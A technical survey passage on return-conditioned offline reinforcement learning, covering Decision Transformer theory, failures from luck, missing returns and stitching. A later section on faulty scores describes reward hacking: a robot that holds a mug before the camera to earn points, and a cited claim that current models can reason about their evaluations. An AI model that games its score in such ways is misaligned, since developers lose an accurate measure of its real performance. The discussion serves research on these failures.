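Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis fits this pattern. Their guarantees for the two methods are nearly the same, except that a clone of the top 10% learns from only a tenth of the episodes. A return-conditioned model can also learn from poor episodes, for instance how the arm moves or how a ball bounces. But it has to learn a more complicated function that covers bad play as well as good.

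That extra difficulty can substantially reduce performance. Emmons and colleagues tested several methods on recordings of a four-legged robot in a maze, where the return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In one medium-sized maze, a clone of the successful episodes scored 42.1 out of 100, their own return-conditioned network scored 4.5, and Decision Transformer scored 1.0. In theory, filtering and conditioning on success should give the same result here. One likely reason for the gap is that successes were rare, so a network could predict most recorded actions well while nearly ignoring the return. Filtering avoids this problem by removing the failed episodes before training.

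The opposite happened with a small set of human demonstrations of kitchen tasks. Training on only the best tenth reduced the clone's score from 65.0 to 4.0, presumably because so little data remained. Conditioning on return scored 1.5, but conditioning on a goal state with every subtask complete scored 50.2.

Filtering and return conditioning both require some trial runs. Chen and colleagues point out that the only way to find the best cut-off for filtering is to test several in the environment. The same is true of the target return, which Emmons and colleagues tuned separately for each task.

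### When the model achieves the return it is asked for

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives three conditions under which a return-conditioned policy comes close to its target return. It assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent the conditioned policy exactly. Let T be the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and let f(s) be the target return in situation s.

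1. **The target return occurs in the data.** From every starting situation, the demonstrators achieve exactly the target with probability at least α.
2. **The environment is nearly deterministic.** Each action in each situation has a usual reward and a usual next situation. The chance of anything else happening is at most ε at each step. The starting situation can still be random.
3. **The target is updated consistently.** It falls by exactly the reward received, so that f(s) = f(s′) + r, where r is the reward and s′ the next situation.

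The average shortfall is then at most

E[f(s₁)] − J ≤ ε (1/α + 2) T²

where s₁ is the starting situation, E averages over starting situations, and J is the policy's expected return.

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the shortfall disappears. Conditioning on the best possible return then gives an optimal policy, however badly the demonstrators usually performed, as long as they sometimes achieved that return. The 20-step task meets all three conditions, with α = 0.163 and ε = 0, so conditioning on success works perfectly there.

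When ε is above zero, the bound has one factor of T because something unusual can happen at any of the T steps, and another because an episode that goes off course can lose up to T points. The bound includes a 2 because unusual events that occur while the policy acts are counted twice, once in working out which actions it will choose and once in comparing the usual return of those actions with the actual one.

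The 1/α comes from Bayes' rule, which divides by α, the fraction of recorded episodes that reached the target. Suppose a wrong action reaches the target only through a fluke with probability ε. Such flukes are rare among all recorded episodes, but they can be up to 1/α times as common among those that reached the target, which are the episodes the model learns from.

For a pass-or-fail task, an episode can lose at most one point, so the same proof bounds the loss by ε(1/α + 2)T. Suppose an unusual event happens on at most one step in 2,000 and the task takes 20 steps. If 16.3% of recorded episodes succeeded (α = 0.163), the loss is at most about 8 percentage points, leaving a success rate of about 92% or higher. If only 1% had succeeded, the bound would be 102 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which the loss is as large as the bound,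 up to a constant factor, because luck produced the high returns.

With limited data, α matters even in a deterministic environment because it determines how many recorded episodes reach the target. In some tasks, that number shrinks exponentially as the episodes get longer.

The second condition is awkward for tasks with continuous rewards, such as rewards for a robot's speed, because any tiny variation counts as an unusual event. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) prove a version that tolerates small variations in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their version also accounts for limited data, which adds a random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes.

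### How closely trained models follow their targets

Chen and colleagues varied Decision Transformer's target return over a wide range and found that the return it achieved rose with the target on every task they tested. Achieved and target returns matched almost perfectly on Pong and two of the locomotion tasks. In the Atari game Seaquest, a target above the best return in the data produced some further improvement. The theorem does not cover this case, since α would be zero, so the improvement must come from the network's ability to generalise.

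Emmons and colleagues found a much less orderly relationship between target and actual return on recordings that combined a mediocre walking policy with an expert one. Their network could imitate either policy but nothing in between. A target of 100 produced the mediocre walker, with a return of about 70, while a target of 110 produced the expert, with a return of about 105. Someone who asked for 100 would have had no warning that a slightly higher target would produce the expert.

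For some uses, overshooting and undershooting a target both matter. Wachi and colleagues tested a variant of Decision Transformer that takes two targets, one for reward and one for a safety cost, such as the amount of contact with hazards. Some policies exceeded the target cost, and others were needlessly cautious. The researchers addressed this by adjusting both targets through cautious trials after training.

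### A generalist trained on 41 Atari games

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of return conditioning on a generalist agent in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*. They trained one model with 200 million parameters to play 41 Atari games. The demonstrators were DQN reinforcement-learning agents, each trained on a single game. The data came from two training runs per game, with 50 saved versions of the agent from each run and a million steps of play from each version. The researchers used all 4.1 billion steps, from unskilled early play to expert performance, without filtering or rebalancing them.

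A single target return would make little sense across 41 games, because a superb score in one may be impossible in another. Lee and colleagues therefore had the model choose its own target at every step. It looks at the screen and predicts a probability for each possible return-to-go, from −20 to 100, with every gain or loss of points in the game counting as +1 or −1. The program then multiplies the probability of each return R by

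exp(10 × (R + 20) / 120)

and draws a target from the result. The model picks its action to suit that target.

An extra 30 points of return multiplies a target's weight by about 12. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance of 10 more points, just under 40% for 40 points, and one in 100,000 for 100 points. After weighting, it draws a target of 40 points 89% of the time, 10 points 11% of the time and 100 points only 0.3% of the time. The targets are therefore high but still plausible in the current position. By Bayes' rule, drawing targets this way is equivalent to multiplying the probability of each demonstrated action by the average weight of the returns that followed it, which is similar to cloning the best episodes but with gradual weighting instead of a cutoff.

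Lee and colleagues scored each game so that 0% is random play and 100% is human level, then averaged the middle half of the scores. The model scored 126%, compared with 101% for its training data. Models trained on single games still did better than the generalist.

The 126% comes from one training run. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller, 40-million-parameter model five times, and its scores averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the large model's results vary by a similar amount, its lead over the data is unlikely to be luck. But the smaller model did not beat the data, so return conditioning was not enough by itself.

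In the evaluation, the model may also have played easier versions of the games than the demonstrators did. Lee and colleagues switched off "sticky actions", a setting that makes the game randomly repeat the player's last action. This brings the games closer to the deterministic environments of Theorem 1 and would give the model an advantage over any demonstrator that had played with the setting on.

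Comparing the model with plain cloning avoids this problem, because both models played under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues trained a clone with the same architecture and data but without returns. They report that the return-conditioned model did better in 31 of the 41 games, although it is ahead in 35 in their table of raw scores, sometimes by very little. It scored 5,174 to the clone's 1,176 on Seaquest and 291 to 186 on Breakout, but lost 5 to 63 on Bank Heist. Both models sampled their actions after excluding the least likely ones. The paper does not compare return conditioning with a fully greedy clone, so some of the gain might have been possible without rewards.

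Lee and colleagues also trained 40-million-parameter models on only the top 10% of episodes from each game. This improved the clone but made the return-conditioned model worse. The return-conditioned model trained on all the episodes beat the clone trained on the best ones. A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation here than in Chen and colleagues' Atari experiment, because the top 10% still contained a lot of play. Lee and colleagues argue that poor play is more varied and teaches a model about the consequences of bad decisions.

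Return conditioning did worse with convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, than with transformers. It still beat conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, when both used the same convolutional design.

Lee and colleagues found that conservative Q-learning did not improve as its networks grew, and concluded that return conditioning scaled better. Later in 2022, *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* overturned that conclusion. It trained larger value-estimating networks on flawed data from 40 Atari games and exceeded human scores in 40% of them. Even on near-optimal data, this approach outperformed supervised models with 200 million parameters while using as few as half that number.

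## When luck or faulty scoring is mistaken for skill

Conditioning on success works perfectly in the 20-step task because the outcome depends only on the actions. Suppose instead that the wrong action that A and B share at one step is harmless half of the time. They take it in 60% of episodes, so among successful episodes the right action at that step accounts for 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 57%, and the wrong one for 43%. A model conditioned on success copies these proportions, but its wrong actions still do harm half of the time, so it succeeds in about 79% of episodes. A policy that always took the right action would succeed every time. More recordings would not help, because the successful ones leave out the attempts in which the same wrong action failed.

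### Copying a lucky bet

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the model loses money on average. An agent chooses once among three actions. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half of the time and loses 6 otherwise, averaging −2.5. The other gamble averages about −5 and never pays exactly 1. The demonstrators choose each action a third of the time.

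Suppose we ask for a return of 1. The safe action always produces it and the first gamble produces it half of the time, so two thirds of the recordings with this return show the safe action and one third show the gamble. With unlimited data, the model copies these proportions and earns

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

This is better than the demonstrators' average of about −2.2, but the model could have scored 1 every time. If we raise the target to the second gamble's winning reward, the model will choose that gamble every time and average about −5.

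Always picking the most probable action happens to fix the first problem, because given a return of 1, that is the safe action. This would fail if the demonstrators had chosen the first gamble more than twice as often as the safe action.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between two actions. The first returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while the second always returns 10. A model conditioned on 100, the best return in the data, always chooses the first action and earns an average return of 1.

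Russo shows how luck is more easily mistaken for skill as the target return rises. In his example, one option averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that, while 99 volatile options average 0.5 and mostly pay close to 0 or 1. The reliable option pays more than 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with 30% for a typical volatile one, so conditioning on a return above 0.8 favours the reliable option. But it pays more than 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the volatile one, so conditioning on a return above 0.99 favours the volatile option.

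This is consistent with Russo's proof that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. For graded returns between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds only if the success label reflects the whole return, for instance by marking an episode with a return of 0.7 as a success with 70% probability. A cut-off at 0.99 treats a return of 0.98 as a failure, so it rewards reaching 0.99 rather than a high average return.

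Other training methods can have a similar problem. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) examines a method that learns most from actions that were both unlikely and better than expected. Suppose a slot machine pays $50 once in 100 plays, while the alternative always pays $1. Each win looks like a breakthrough, although the machine averages only 50 cents a play. In an image-recognition test, the researchers added random noise to the reward for one particular answer. The method's performance collapsed once the noise reached a certain level, while that of a standard policy-gradient method declined gradually.

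### When no target helps

In the gambling examples, a more careful choice of target or action would have avoided the loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a case where no target does. There are two slot machines, which pay either 1 or nothing. The good machine wins with probability 1 − ε, but the demonstrators choose it only a fraction ε of the time. The bad machine wins with probability ε, and they choose it the rest of the time. With ε = 0.1, a typical set of 1,000 recordings looks like this:

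| Machine | Plays | Wins | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Bad | 900 | 90 | 10% |

Each machine produces half of the wins in the data, so a model conditioned on winning chooses each machine half of the time and wins 50% of its plays. That is better than the demonstrators' 18%, but below the 90% it would win by always choosing the good machine. The only other return in the data is 0, and a model conditioned on 0 chooses the bad machine almost every time.

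The general loss is ½ − ε, so it grows as the environment becomes more predictable. With ε = 0.01, each machine gives its usual result 99% of the time, yet the model wins only half of its plays. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because only about 2% of the recordings reach the target.

The recordings contain enough information to tell the machines apart, since the good one won 90 of 100 plays and the bad one won 90 of 900. Conditioning on a win ignores the bad machine's 810 losses, which would reveal the difference. Methods that estimate the value of each action compare the two win rates.

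### The condition for a reliable target

Paster and colleagues worked out exactly when a model can reach its target every time. Their theorem assumes that the target z occurs in the data, that data is unlimited, and that the model sees the whole history and matches the recorded actions perfectly. The model then always reaches z if and only if, at every step,

P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z)

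Here s₀ is the starting situation, sₜ is the situation at step t, and the a's are the actions in between. Both sides are frequencies in the recordings, and the right side counts only the episodes that reached the target. So knowing that an episode reached the target must not help predict how the environment responded to the actions.

In the gambling example, a return of 1 fails this test because the first gamble wins half of the time overall but every time among the episodes with that return. The target "take the safe action" passes. So does "take the worst gamble", because the test covers only whether the model can reach a target, not whether the target is worth reaching.

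As with plain cloning, a model that matches the recordings at every step also matches them over whole episodes. Training makes the model's actions match those in the recordings that reached the target. If the environment also responds as it did in those recordings, all the model's episodes will reach the target too.

The theorem in an early draft of Paster and colleagues' paper required only that the target add no information about the next situation once the current situation and action were known. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem uses the full history. Paster and colleagues report that policies without memory still worked well in their experiments.

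In a deterministic environment, any return in the data passes the test, since the actions fully determine how the environment responds. Paster and colleagues argue that the problem went unnoticed for so long because researchers had mostly tested return conditioning on Atari games and simulated robots, which are nearly deterministic. Driving and conversation are not deterministic, largely because other people's behaviour is hard to predict.

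### Replacing returns with group averages

ESPER, the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, sorts the recorded episodes into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was. It then conditions on each group's average return. The method has three stages:

1. **Grouping.** One neural network reads each episode and assigns it to a group. A second network uses the group to predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to predict the environment's next response. The grouping network learns to help the second network and hinder the third, so that the groups describe behaviour and leave out chance.
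2. **Relabelling.** ESPER estimates the average return of each group and gives that number to every episode in it.
3. **Conditioning.** A model learns to predict actions from the new labels in the same way as an ordinary return-conditioned model.

In the gambling example, there should be one group for each action. Winning and losing bets on the first gamble then both get the label −2.5. Only the safe action has the label 1, so asking for 1 always produces the safe action.

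Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly, except that it failed to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time. The player going first can force a win, but can also gamble on stacking four pieces in that column. Half of the data came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always gambled. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, new tiles appeared at random and the agent earned 1 point for making a tile worth 128. The data came from a random player and a trained expert.

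The table gives each method's average return, which cannot exceed 1 in any of the games. For the conditioned models, it is the average at the best target return.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two figures for Decision Transformer on Connect Four. Its results table lists 0.80, but the text gives a limit of 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24, which makes the lower figure more plausible. ESPER scores highest with either figure, but the order of the other two methods depends on which is right.

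The comparison with conservative Q-learning slightly favours ESPER, because the researchers tuned ESPER's settings for each game but used a standard implementation of conservative Q-learning with default settings. The comparison with return conditioning is stronger, since both models used the same policy network and training code. On 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 steps to 5 million brought ESPER closer to its targets but did not improve the return-conditioned model. The theory predicts this result if the problem is luck rather than a shortage of data.

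ESPER also performs about as well as Decision Transformer where luck plays almost no part, averaging 64.2 points to Decision Transformer's 62.7 across nine data sets from nearly deterministic robot simulations. In such environments, each episode can form its own group, and ESPER then becomes ordinary return conditioning. Its main weakness is the grouping stage, which requires a reasonably accurate model of the environment and can be sensitive to training settings.

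### Separating actions from chance

Yang and colleagues identify two further weaknesses in ESPER. Its third network predicts only the next situation, so a random reward that isn't reflected in that situation can still influence the groups. ESPER also gives the same label to groups with the same average return, even if they contain very different strategies, and the model may then blend those strategies.

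Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on a learned summary z of how the episode continues. Training requires that

MI(rₜ; z | history, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁; z | history, aₜ) = 0

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. The summary can describe the agent's later choices, but it must not help to predict the next reward or situation once the history and action are known.

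A separate network learns the average return that follows each summary. To act, the program samples many possible summaries, picks the one with the highest predicted return, and follows it. Yang and colleagues prove that this prediction equals the policy's average return if the data reflect the real environment, training finds the exact solution, and the two constraints hold.

The method also solves the slot-machine problem. The summary can record which machine the agent plays but not whether it wins, so the program compares the machines' average returns, 0.9 and 0.1, and picks the better one, however rarely the demonstrators chose it. When Yang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 recorded plays, their method came close to the best possible result at every setting, while return conditioning and cloning only the wins both favoured neither machine.

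On FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice and sometimes slides sideways, Dichotomy of Control did about as well as Decision Transformer when the demonstrators were fairly good. When 70% of the demonstrators' moves were random, Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy, while Decision Transformer did little better than plain cloning. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise. However, it does not combine the good parts of different episodes.

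Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ACT*, instead replace the return with an estimate of each action's advantage, which averages over later luck. *DT-JEPA* (2026) proposes conditioning on a prediction of the future made from the history. It argues that many different futures share the same return, so a richer description should give the model more information about what comes next.

That is almost the opposite of Yang and colleagues' reasoning, because a fuller description of the future may include more of its luck. A prediction based only on past observations and actions avoids this problem because it cannot reveal future chance events. But it also gives an ideal sequence model no new information, because the model already has the history. It may make learning easier, but it cannot by itself steer the model towards better behaviour than its demonstrators showed.

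### When the score itself is wrong

A return can also be misleading in a perfectly predictable environment if the score doesn't measure what the developer wants. Suppose an episode's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Episodes with a score of 3 then have an average true quality of 1.5, because quality and error have the same distribution and so contribute equally to the score on average. An episode with a quality of 1.5 and an error of 1.5 is about nine times as likely as one with a quality of 3 and no error.

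More generally, the average quality of episodes with score u is

u × var(quality) / [var(quality) + var(error)]

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. They argue that any inexact measure has this problem. In this simple form it is disappointing but not dangerous, because episodes with a score of 6 still have a higher average quality, 3, than those with a score of 3.

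*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. If all scores are equally noisy, though, halving them doesn't change how the episodes rank. The correction matters more when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 implies an average quality of 2.4 if the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.6 if it has a standard deviation of 2.

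When a model copies the high-scoring episodes and is asked for a score of 3, the result depends on what caused the scoring error. If a tired judge gave some of those episodes too many points, the model's own episodes will score about 1.5, and the developer will notice the shortfall. If the demonstrators' behaviour caused the error, the model may copy that behaviour too. Its episodes will then score 3, and the developer won't be able to tell from the score that their quality is only 1.5.

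### Why extreme scores are the least trustworthy

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Suppose instead that the scoring is exact in 999 out of 1,000 episodes, and a glitch adds 10 points in the other one. True quality is again a standard normal variable, independent of the glitch.

| Minimum score requested | Share of those episodes with the glitch | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
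| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |

Asking the agent for a higher score improves quality up to a point, after which quality falls almost back to the demonstrators' average of 0. At very high scores, excellent episodes are rarer than glitches, so such a score is mostly evidence of a glitch.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors have a heavy enough tail, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, then as the score cut-off rises, the average quality of the episodes above it returns to the overall average. If extreme errors become rare fast enough, as with a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising without limit.

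A high target score can also be worse than no target if the glitched episodes are of lower quality. If those in the table had an average quality of −1, asking for a score of at least 4 would give an average quality of about −0.84. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the mismatch between measure and goal.

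Reward hacking is a likely source of such errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as behaviour that maximises the score while undermining or bypassing the real objective. Suppose a robot gets a point for every second that a mug appears on camera to be in the cupboard, and in a few recordings the gripper holds the mug in front of the lens. Those recordings get all the highest scores, because a robot that does the task properly gets no points until it has carried the mug across the kitchen. A model asked for one of those scores is likely to use the same trick, even though it does not aim to cheat.

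Manheim and Garrabrant describe two mechanisms that fit this example. A measure may track the goal over its ordinary range but fail at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Or someone may change the measure directly, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything.

The experiments on luck tested return-conditioned agents directly, but the evidence on faulty scores comes from other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) optimised language models against a learned reward model and measured the results with a separate "gold standard" reward. True performance rose and then fell, according to the summary in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and the pattern was less pronounced with larger reward models and more data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes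 that training on human preferences can be read as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes. That makes the result relevant here, although conditioning on a fixed set of recordings involves no search for new ways to raise the score.

The 2022 experiments did not cover deliberate manipulation either, because the researchers considered their models too weak for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes current models as able to reason about how they are being evaluated, so they may no longer be too weak.

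Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, one model's scores also looked roughly normal, while the other's were ambiguous. This suggests that extreme errors were rare, but the researchers had no separate measure of the texts' true quality. They also say that their theorems on cut-offs assume an independence that probably does not hold in practice.

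None of these studies trained a return-conditioned agent on recordings that included gamed scores and then asked it for an extreme score. By Bayes' rule, the agent should copy the gaming if gamed episodes make up most of the top-scoring recordings. That is less likely with a pass-or-fail score, because honest and gamed successes get the same mark. If 60 recordings out of 100 pass honestly and one passes by a trick, a model conditioned on passing should use the trick in only about one episode in 61.

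## When the data do not contain the requested return

Return conditioning can also fail when outcomes don't depend on chance and the score is accurate, because the data may contain no recordings that reach the target. Suppose A and B always make their shared mistake at step 10 of the 20-step task. In the pass-or-fail version, every recording has a return of 0. Bayes' rule divides by the share of recordings that reached the target, so for a target of 1 it gives 0/0, and there is no right answer for a network to learn.

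If every training example has a return of 0 and we ask for 1, the network still outputs an action, but training hasn't shaped its response to that request. If the return enters the network as a plain number, the weights that multiply it have no effect on predictions during training, so they stay close to their random initial values. Asking for 1 makes those weights affect the output for the first time.

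In the graded version, where every right action earns a point, about 41% of recordings reach the top score of 19. An ideal model with a target of 19 therefore makes only the shared mistake. No recording scores 20. The network may respond to a target of 20 much as it does to 19 and do just as well, but after the mistake at step 10 its remaining target is 11 points with only 10 steps left, which no policy could achieve.

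To get step 10 right, the network would have to choose an action that nobody recorded there. It might manage this if the other steps followed a simple rule, such as pressing whichever button is lit. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar case with a continuous action a and a reward of 1 − a². The best action is 0, but the data contained only actions above 0.5 or below −0.5, with rewards under 0.75. Decision Transformer did not find the better actions in the gap, even when a second network chose its target. Adding a network that predicted the reward helped. Its predictions rose smoothly as the action approached 0, so the researchers could follow the slope, but four unrelated buttons would have no such slope.

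### Returns that are exponentially rare

Sometimes the data contain every action the model needs, but almost never enough of them in one episode. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a task with four states and no randomness in the environment. At the first step, the demonstrators choose a good route half the time and a worse one the other half. A right action keeps the agent on its route and earns 1 point on the good route or half a point on the worse one. A wrong action ends all further rewards. The demonstrators take the right action only 10% of the time on the good route, but 50% of the time on the worse one.

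On the good route, earning k points requires k right actions in a row, which has probability 0.1ᵏ. On the worse route, it requires 2k right actions in a row, which has probability 0.5²ᵏ = 0.25ᵏ. A moderate score is therefore evidence that the demonstrator took the worse route. The table shows what an ideal return-conditioned model would do with 20 steps, counting the wrong action that ends the scoring.

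| Target return | Recordings with that return | Chance that the model takes the good route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 64% |
| 1 | 11% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 in 22 billion | 100% |

With a target of 0, the model favours the good route but then immediately takes a wrong action so as to earn nothing. The worse route can yield at most 9.5 points, so targets above that rule it out, but no realistic data set would contain an episode with such a high return. In an episode of H steps, the useful returns have a probability of the order of 10^(−H/2), so every two extra steps multiply the number of recordings needed by ten. Theorem 1 still guarantees success with unlimited data, since the environment is deterministic.

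One recording in 20 shows a right action on the good route. This action earns a point and leaves the agent where it was, so the best plan is to repeat it. The return label hides this because it also counts the rewards from everything the demonstrator did afterwards.

The scoring rule alone can determine whether good returns are common enough. In a second experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a random walk across a plane with a goal region in the middle. They gave 1 point for each step in the goal and varied the scoring around it. When a surrounding ring cost a point per step, almost any walk that found the goal lost more in the ring than it gained, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive score. The models also struggled when only steps in the goal affected the score. They did well when the reward decreased gradually with distance from the goal, because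 even the returns of walks that missed it reflected how close they had come.

### Asking for more than the data contain

People often set a high target hoping the model will outperform its data. Chen and colleagues saw this happen in Seaquest, but other models perform worse when given a high target. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked several models for an expert's return on nine sets of recordings from simulated robots. The table shows results for the half-cheetah, a running robot, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The feedforward network is the one Emmons and colleagues introduced.

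| Recordings | Feedforward network | The same with protective training | Decision Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mediocre policy | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Mediocre policy's earlier training | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 |
| Average of all nine data sets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

On the first data set, the high target did not hurt Decision Transformer's performance. The model scored about as well as the mediocre policy it had learned from, while the feedforward network's performance collapsed.

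Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the return enters each model. Decision Transformer receives it as a separate item in the sequence, so the attention layers can learn to ignore an unfamiliar value and still predict a sensible action. The feedforward network receives the return and the state as one joint input and can't easily separate them. Suppose the robot's stride in the data grows from 30 to 40 centimetres as returns rise from 30 to 40. If the network continues this trend to a target of 100, the robot will attempt one-metre strides and fall over. To test the explanation, the researchers merged the return with the state in Decision Transformer, and its performance then also dropped quickly for target returns beyond the range of the data.

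The quality of the data also matters. On a walking robot, the feedforward network handled high targets after training on data from a mediocre policy, or from a mix of mediocre and expert policies. It failed after training on recordings made while the mediocre policy was still being trained. Most of those recordings had low returns, so they contained few examples of how to respond to a high target.

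The protective training has two parts. The first trains the network on high-return episodes more often. The second takes the top 5% of episodes, raises their return labels beyond anything in the data, and trains the network to predict the same actions. An extreme target return then produces behaviour like that in the best episodes. On the mediocre half-cheetah data, the second part alone gave a score of 40.7, compared with 4.0 for the first alone.

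The pattern was reversed in mazes with a pass-or-fail score. The highest target in these mazes, 1, already occurs in the data, and relabelling made little difference. Showing the network successes more often raised its success rate in one medium-sized maze from 0% to 26%, which supports the idea that it had not been using the return because successes were so rare.

A protected network can still score higher than the play it was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues trained one on weak play from the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, then asked for five times the best recorded return. It scored well above the best recorded return in both games. Its scores were only 19% of a professional player's in Qbert and 1.4% in Seaquest.

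Whether a target is extreme depends on the returns in the recordings. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), Liu, Yang and colleagues gave the feedforward network targets of 70, 90 and 110 on the same expert scale. As the target rose, the network's score fell from 43 to 37 to 25 with the mediocre half-cheetah data, but rose from 65 to 69 to 106 with mixed mediocre and expert data from the walking robot. All three targets were far above the returns in the half-cheetah recordings, whereas 110 was close to what the expert walker had achieved.

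A return can also be missing from the middle of the range. With the mixed walking data, Emmons and colleagues found that their network could imitate either policy but nothing in between. *Waypoint Transformer* (2023) repeated the test with a different model, which also had trouble reaching targets between 70 and 100.

### Joining parts of different episodes

Stitching means combining good parts of different episodes into a better one that nobody recorded. Suppose a cleaning robot has two moves to reach its charger, and there are two recordings:

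| Recording | First move | Second move | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Door to table | Table to window | 0 |
| 2 | Sofa to table | Table to charger | 1 |

A robot that starts at the door could make the first move from recording 1 and the second from recording 2. But the move from door to table has a return label of 0, because the demonstrator went on to the window. If we ask for a return of 1 at the door, no recording matches. If we ask for 0, the robot reaches the table and then copies the move to the window, because its target is still 0.

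Changing the target to 1 at the table would solve the problem for a model whose input is only its current position. If the input also includes the earlier position at the door, the combination of that history and a target of 1 would still be missing from the data, because the only recorded success began at the sofa.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse a harder version, in which the demonstrators who start at the equivalent of the door choose their first move at random. Half go to the table and half go somewhere useless, but all end with a return of 0. Conditioning on any target in the data therefore doesn't make the right first move more likely, so even a model whose target changes at the ideal moment succeeds only half the time.

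Another experiment tested stitching on a simulated plane with a wall. In some recordings, the agent moved up from the starting area without turning towards the goal, and in others it moved from the left side to the goal. The feedforward network learned to combine the two almost as well as methods that estimate the value of actions. Decision Transformer failed completely because it retained information about where it had started and kept going up.

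The researchers then added recordings that went right from the starting area, away from the useful crossing point, and the feedforward network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the usual first move until it reached a place that successful recordings passed through. Asking for a high return had not helped it choose that move. Its lack of memory therefore helps with one kind of stitching, even though the network performs worse with extreme targets.

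### Choosing targets from the data

A target return should be both high and present in the data. Lin and colleagues argue in their work on Decision Transformer that a target fixed in advance cannot adequately meet both requirements. One remedy is to choose a new target at every step.

Liu and colleagues do this by dropping the rule that the target must fall by exactly the reward received. Their method sets the target to the highest return that any recording earned from the current situation. In the charger example, the target is 0 at the door and becomes 1 at the table, which gives the right second move. They prove that a model with these ideal targets does at least as well as one that updates any feasible starting target in the usual way. When outcomes depend partly on chance, however, the highest recorded return may have been due to luck.

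The method still fails half the time if the demonstrators choose their first move at random, because the best return recorded after either move is 0. Liu and colleagues prove that an extended version, which looks several steps ahead, can find the best policy that the data support.

In realistic tasks, the same situation rarely occurs twice, so a network has to estimate a high percentile of the returns recorded in similar situations. The right percentile depends on how rare success is. In a simple maze where 10% of the recordings reached the goal, the 95th percentile produced stitching, but the 85th, which is still the return of a failed recording, did not. When only 1% reached the goal, the method needed the 99th percentile.

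On the nine robot data sets, the method averaged 66.9 points with the feedforward network, compared with 54.5, 58.2 and 55.9 for fixed targets of 70, 90 and 110. But choosing the best of those three targets for each data set would have averaged 65.2, so most of the improvement can come from avoiding bad targets, without any stitching. The method still saves the trial runs needed to find the best fixed target. With Decision Transformer, which is less sensitive to targets, the average rose only from 74.7 to 76.4. In two medium-sized mazes that require stitching, the feedforward version succeeded less than 1% of the time with either kind of target.

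A generalist agent needs a target return that suits each task. The 41-game Atari model described earlier predicts which returns are possible and then favours high ones, using the same formula in every game. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that this formula could select returns between 60 and 100 even in games whose recordings contained none that high.

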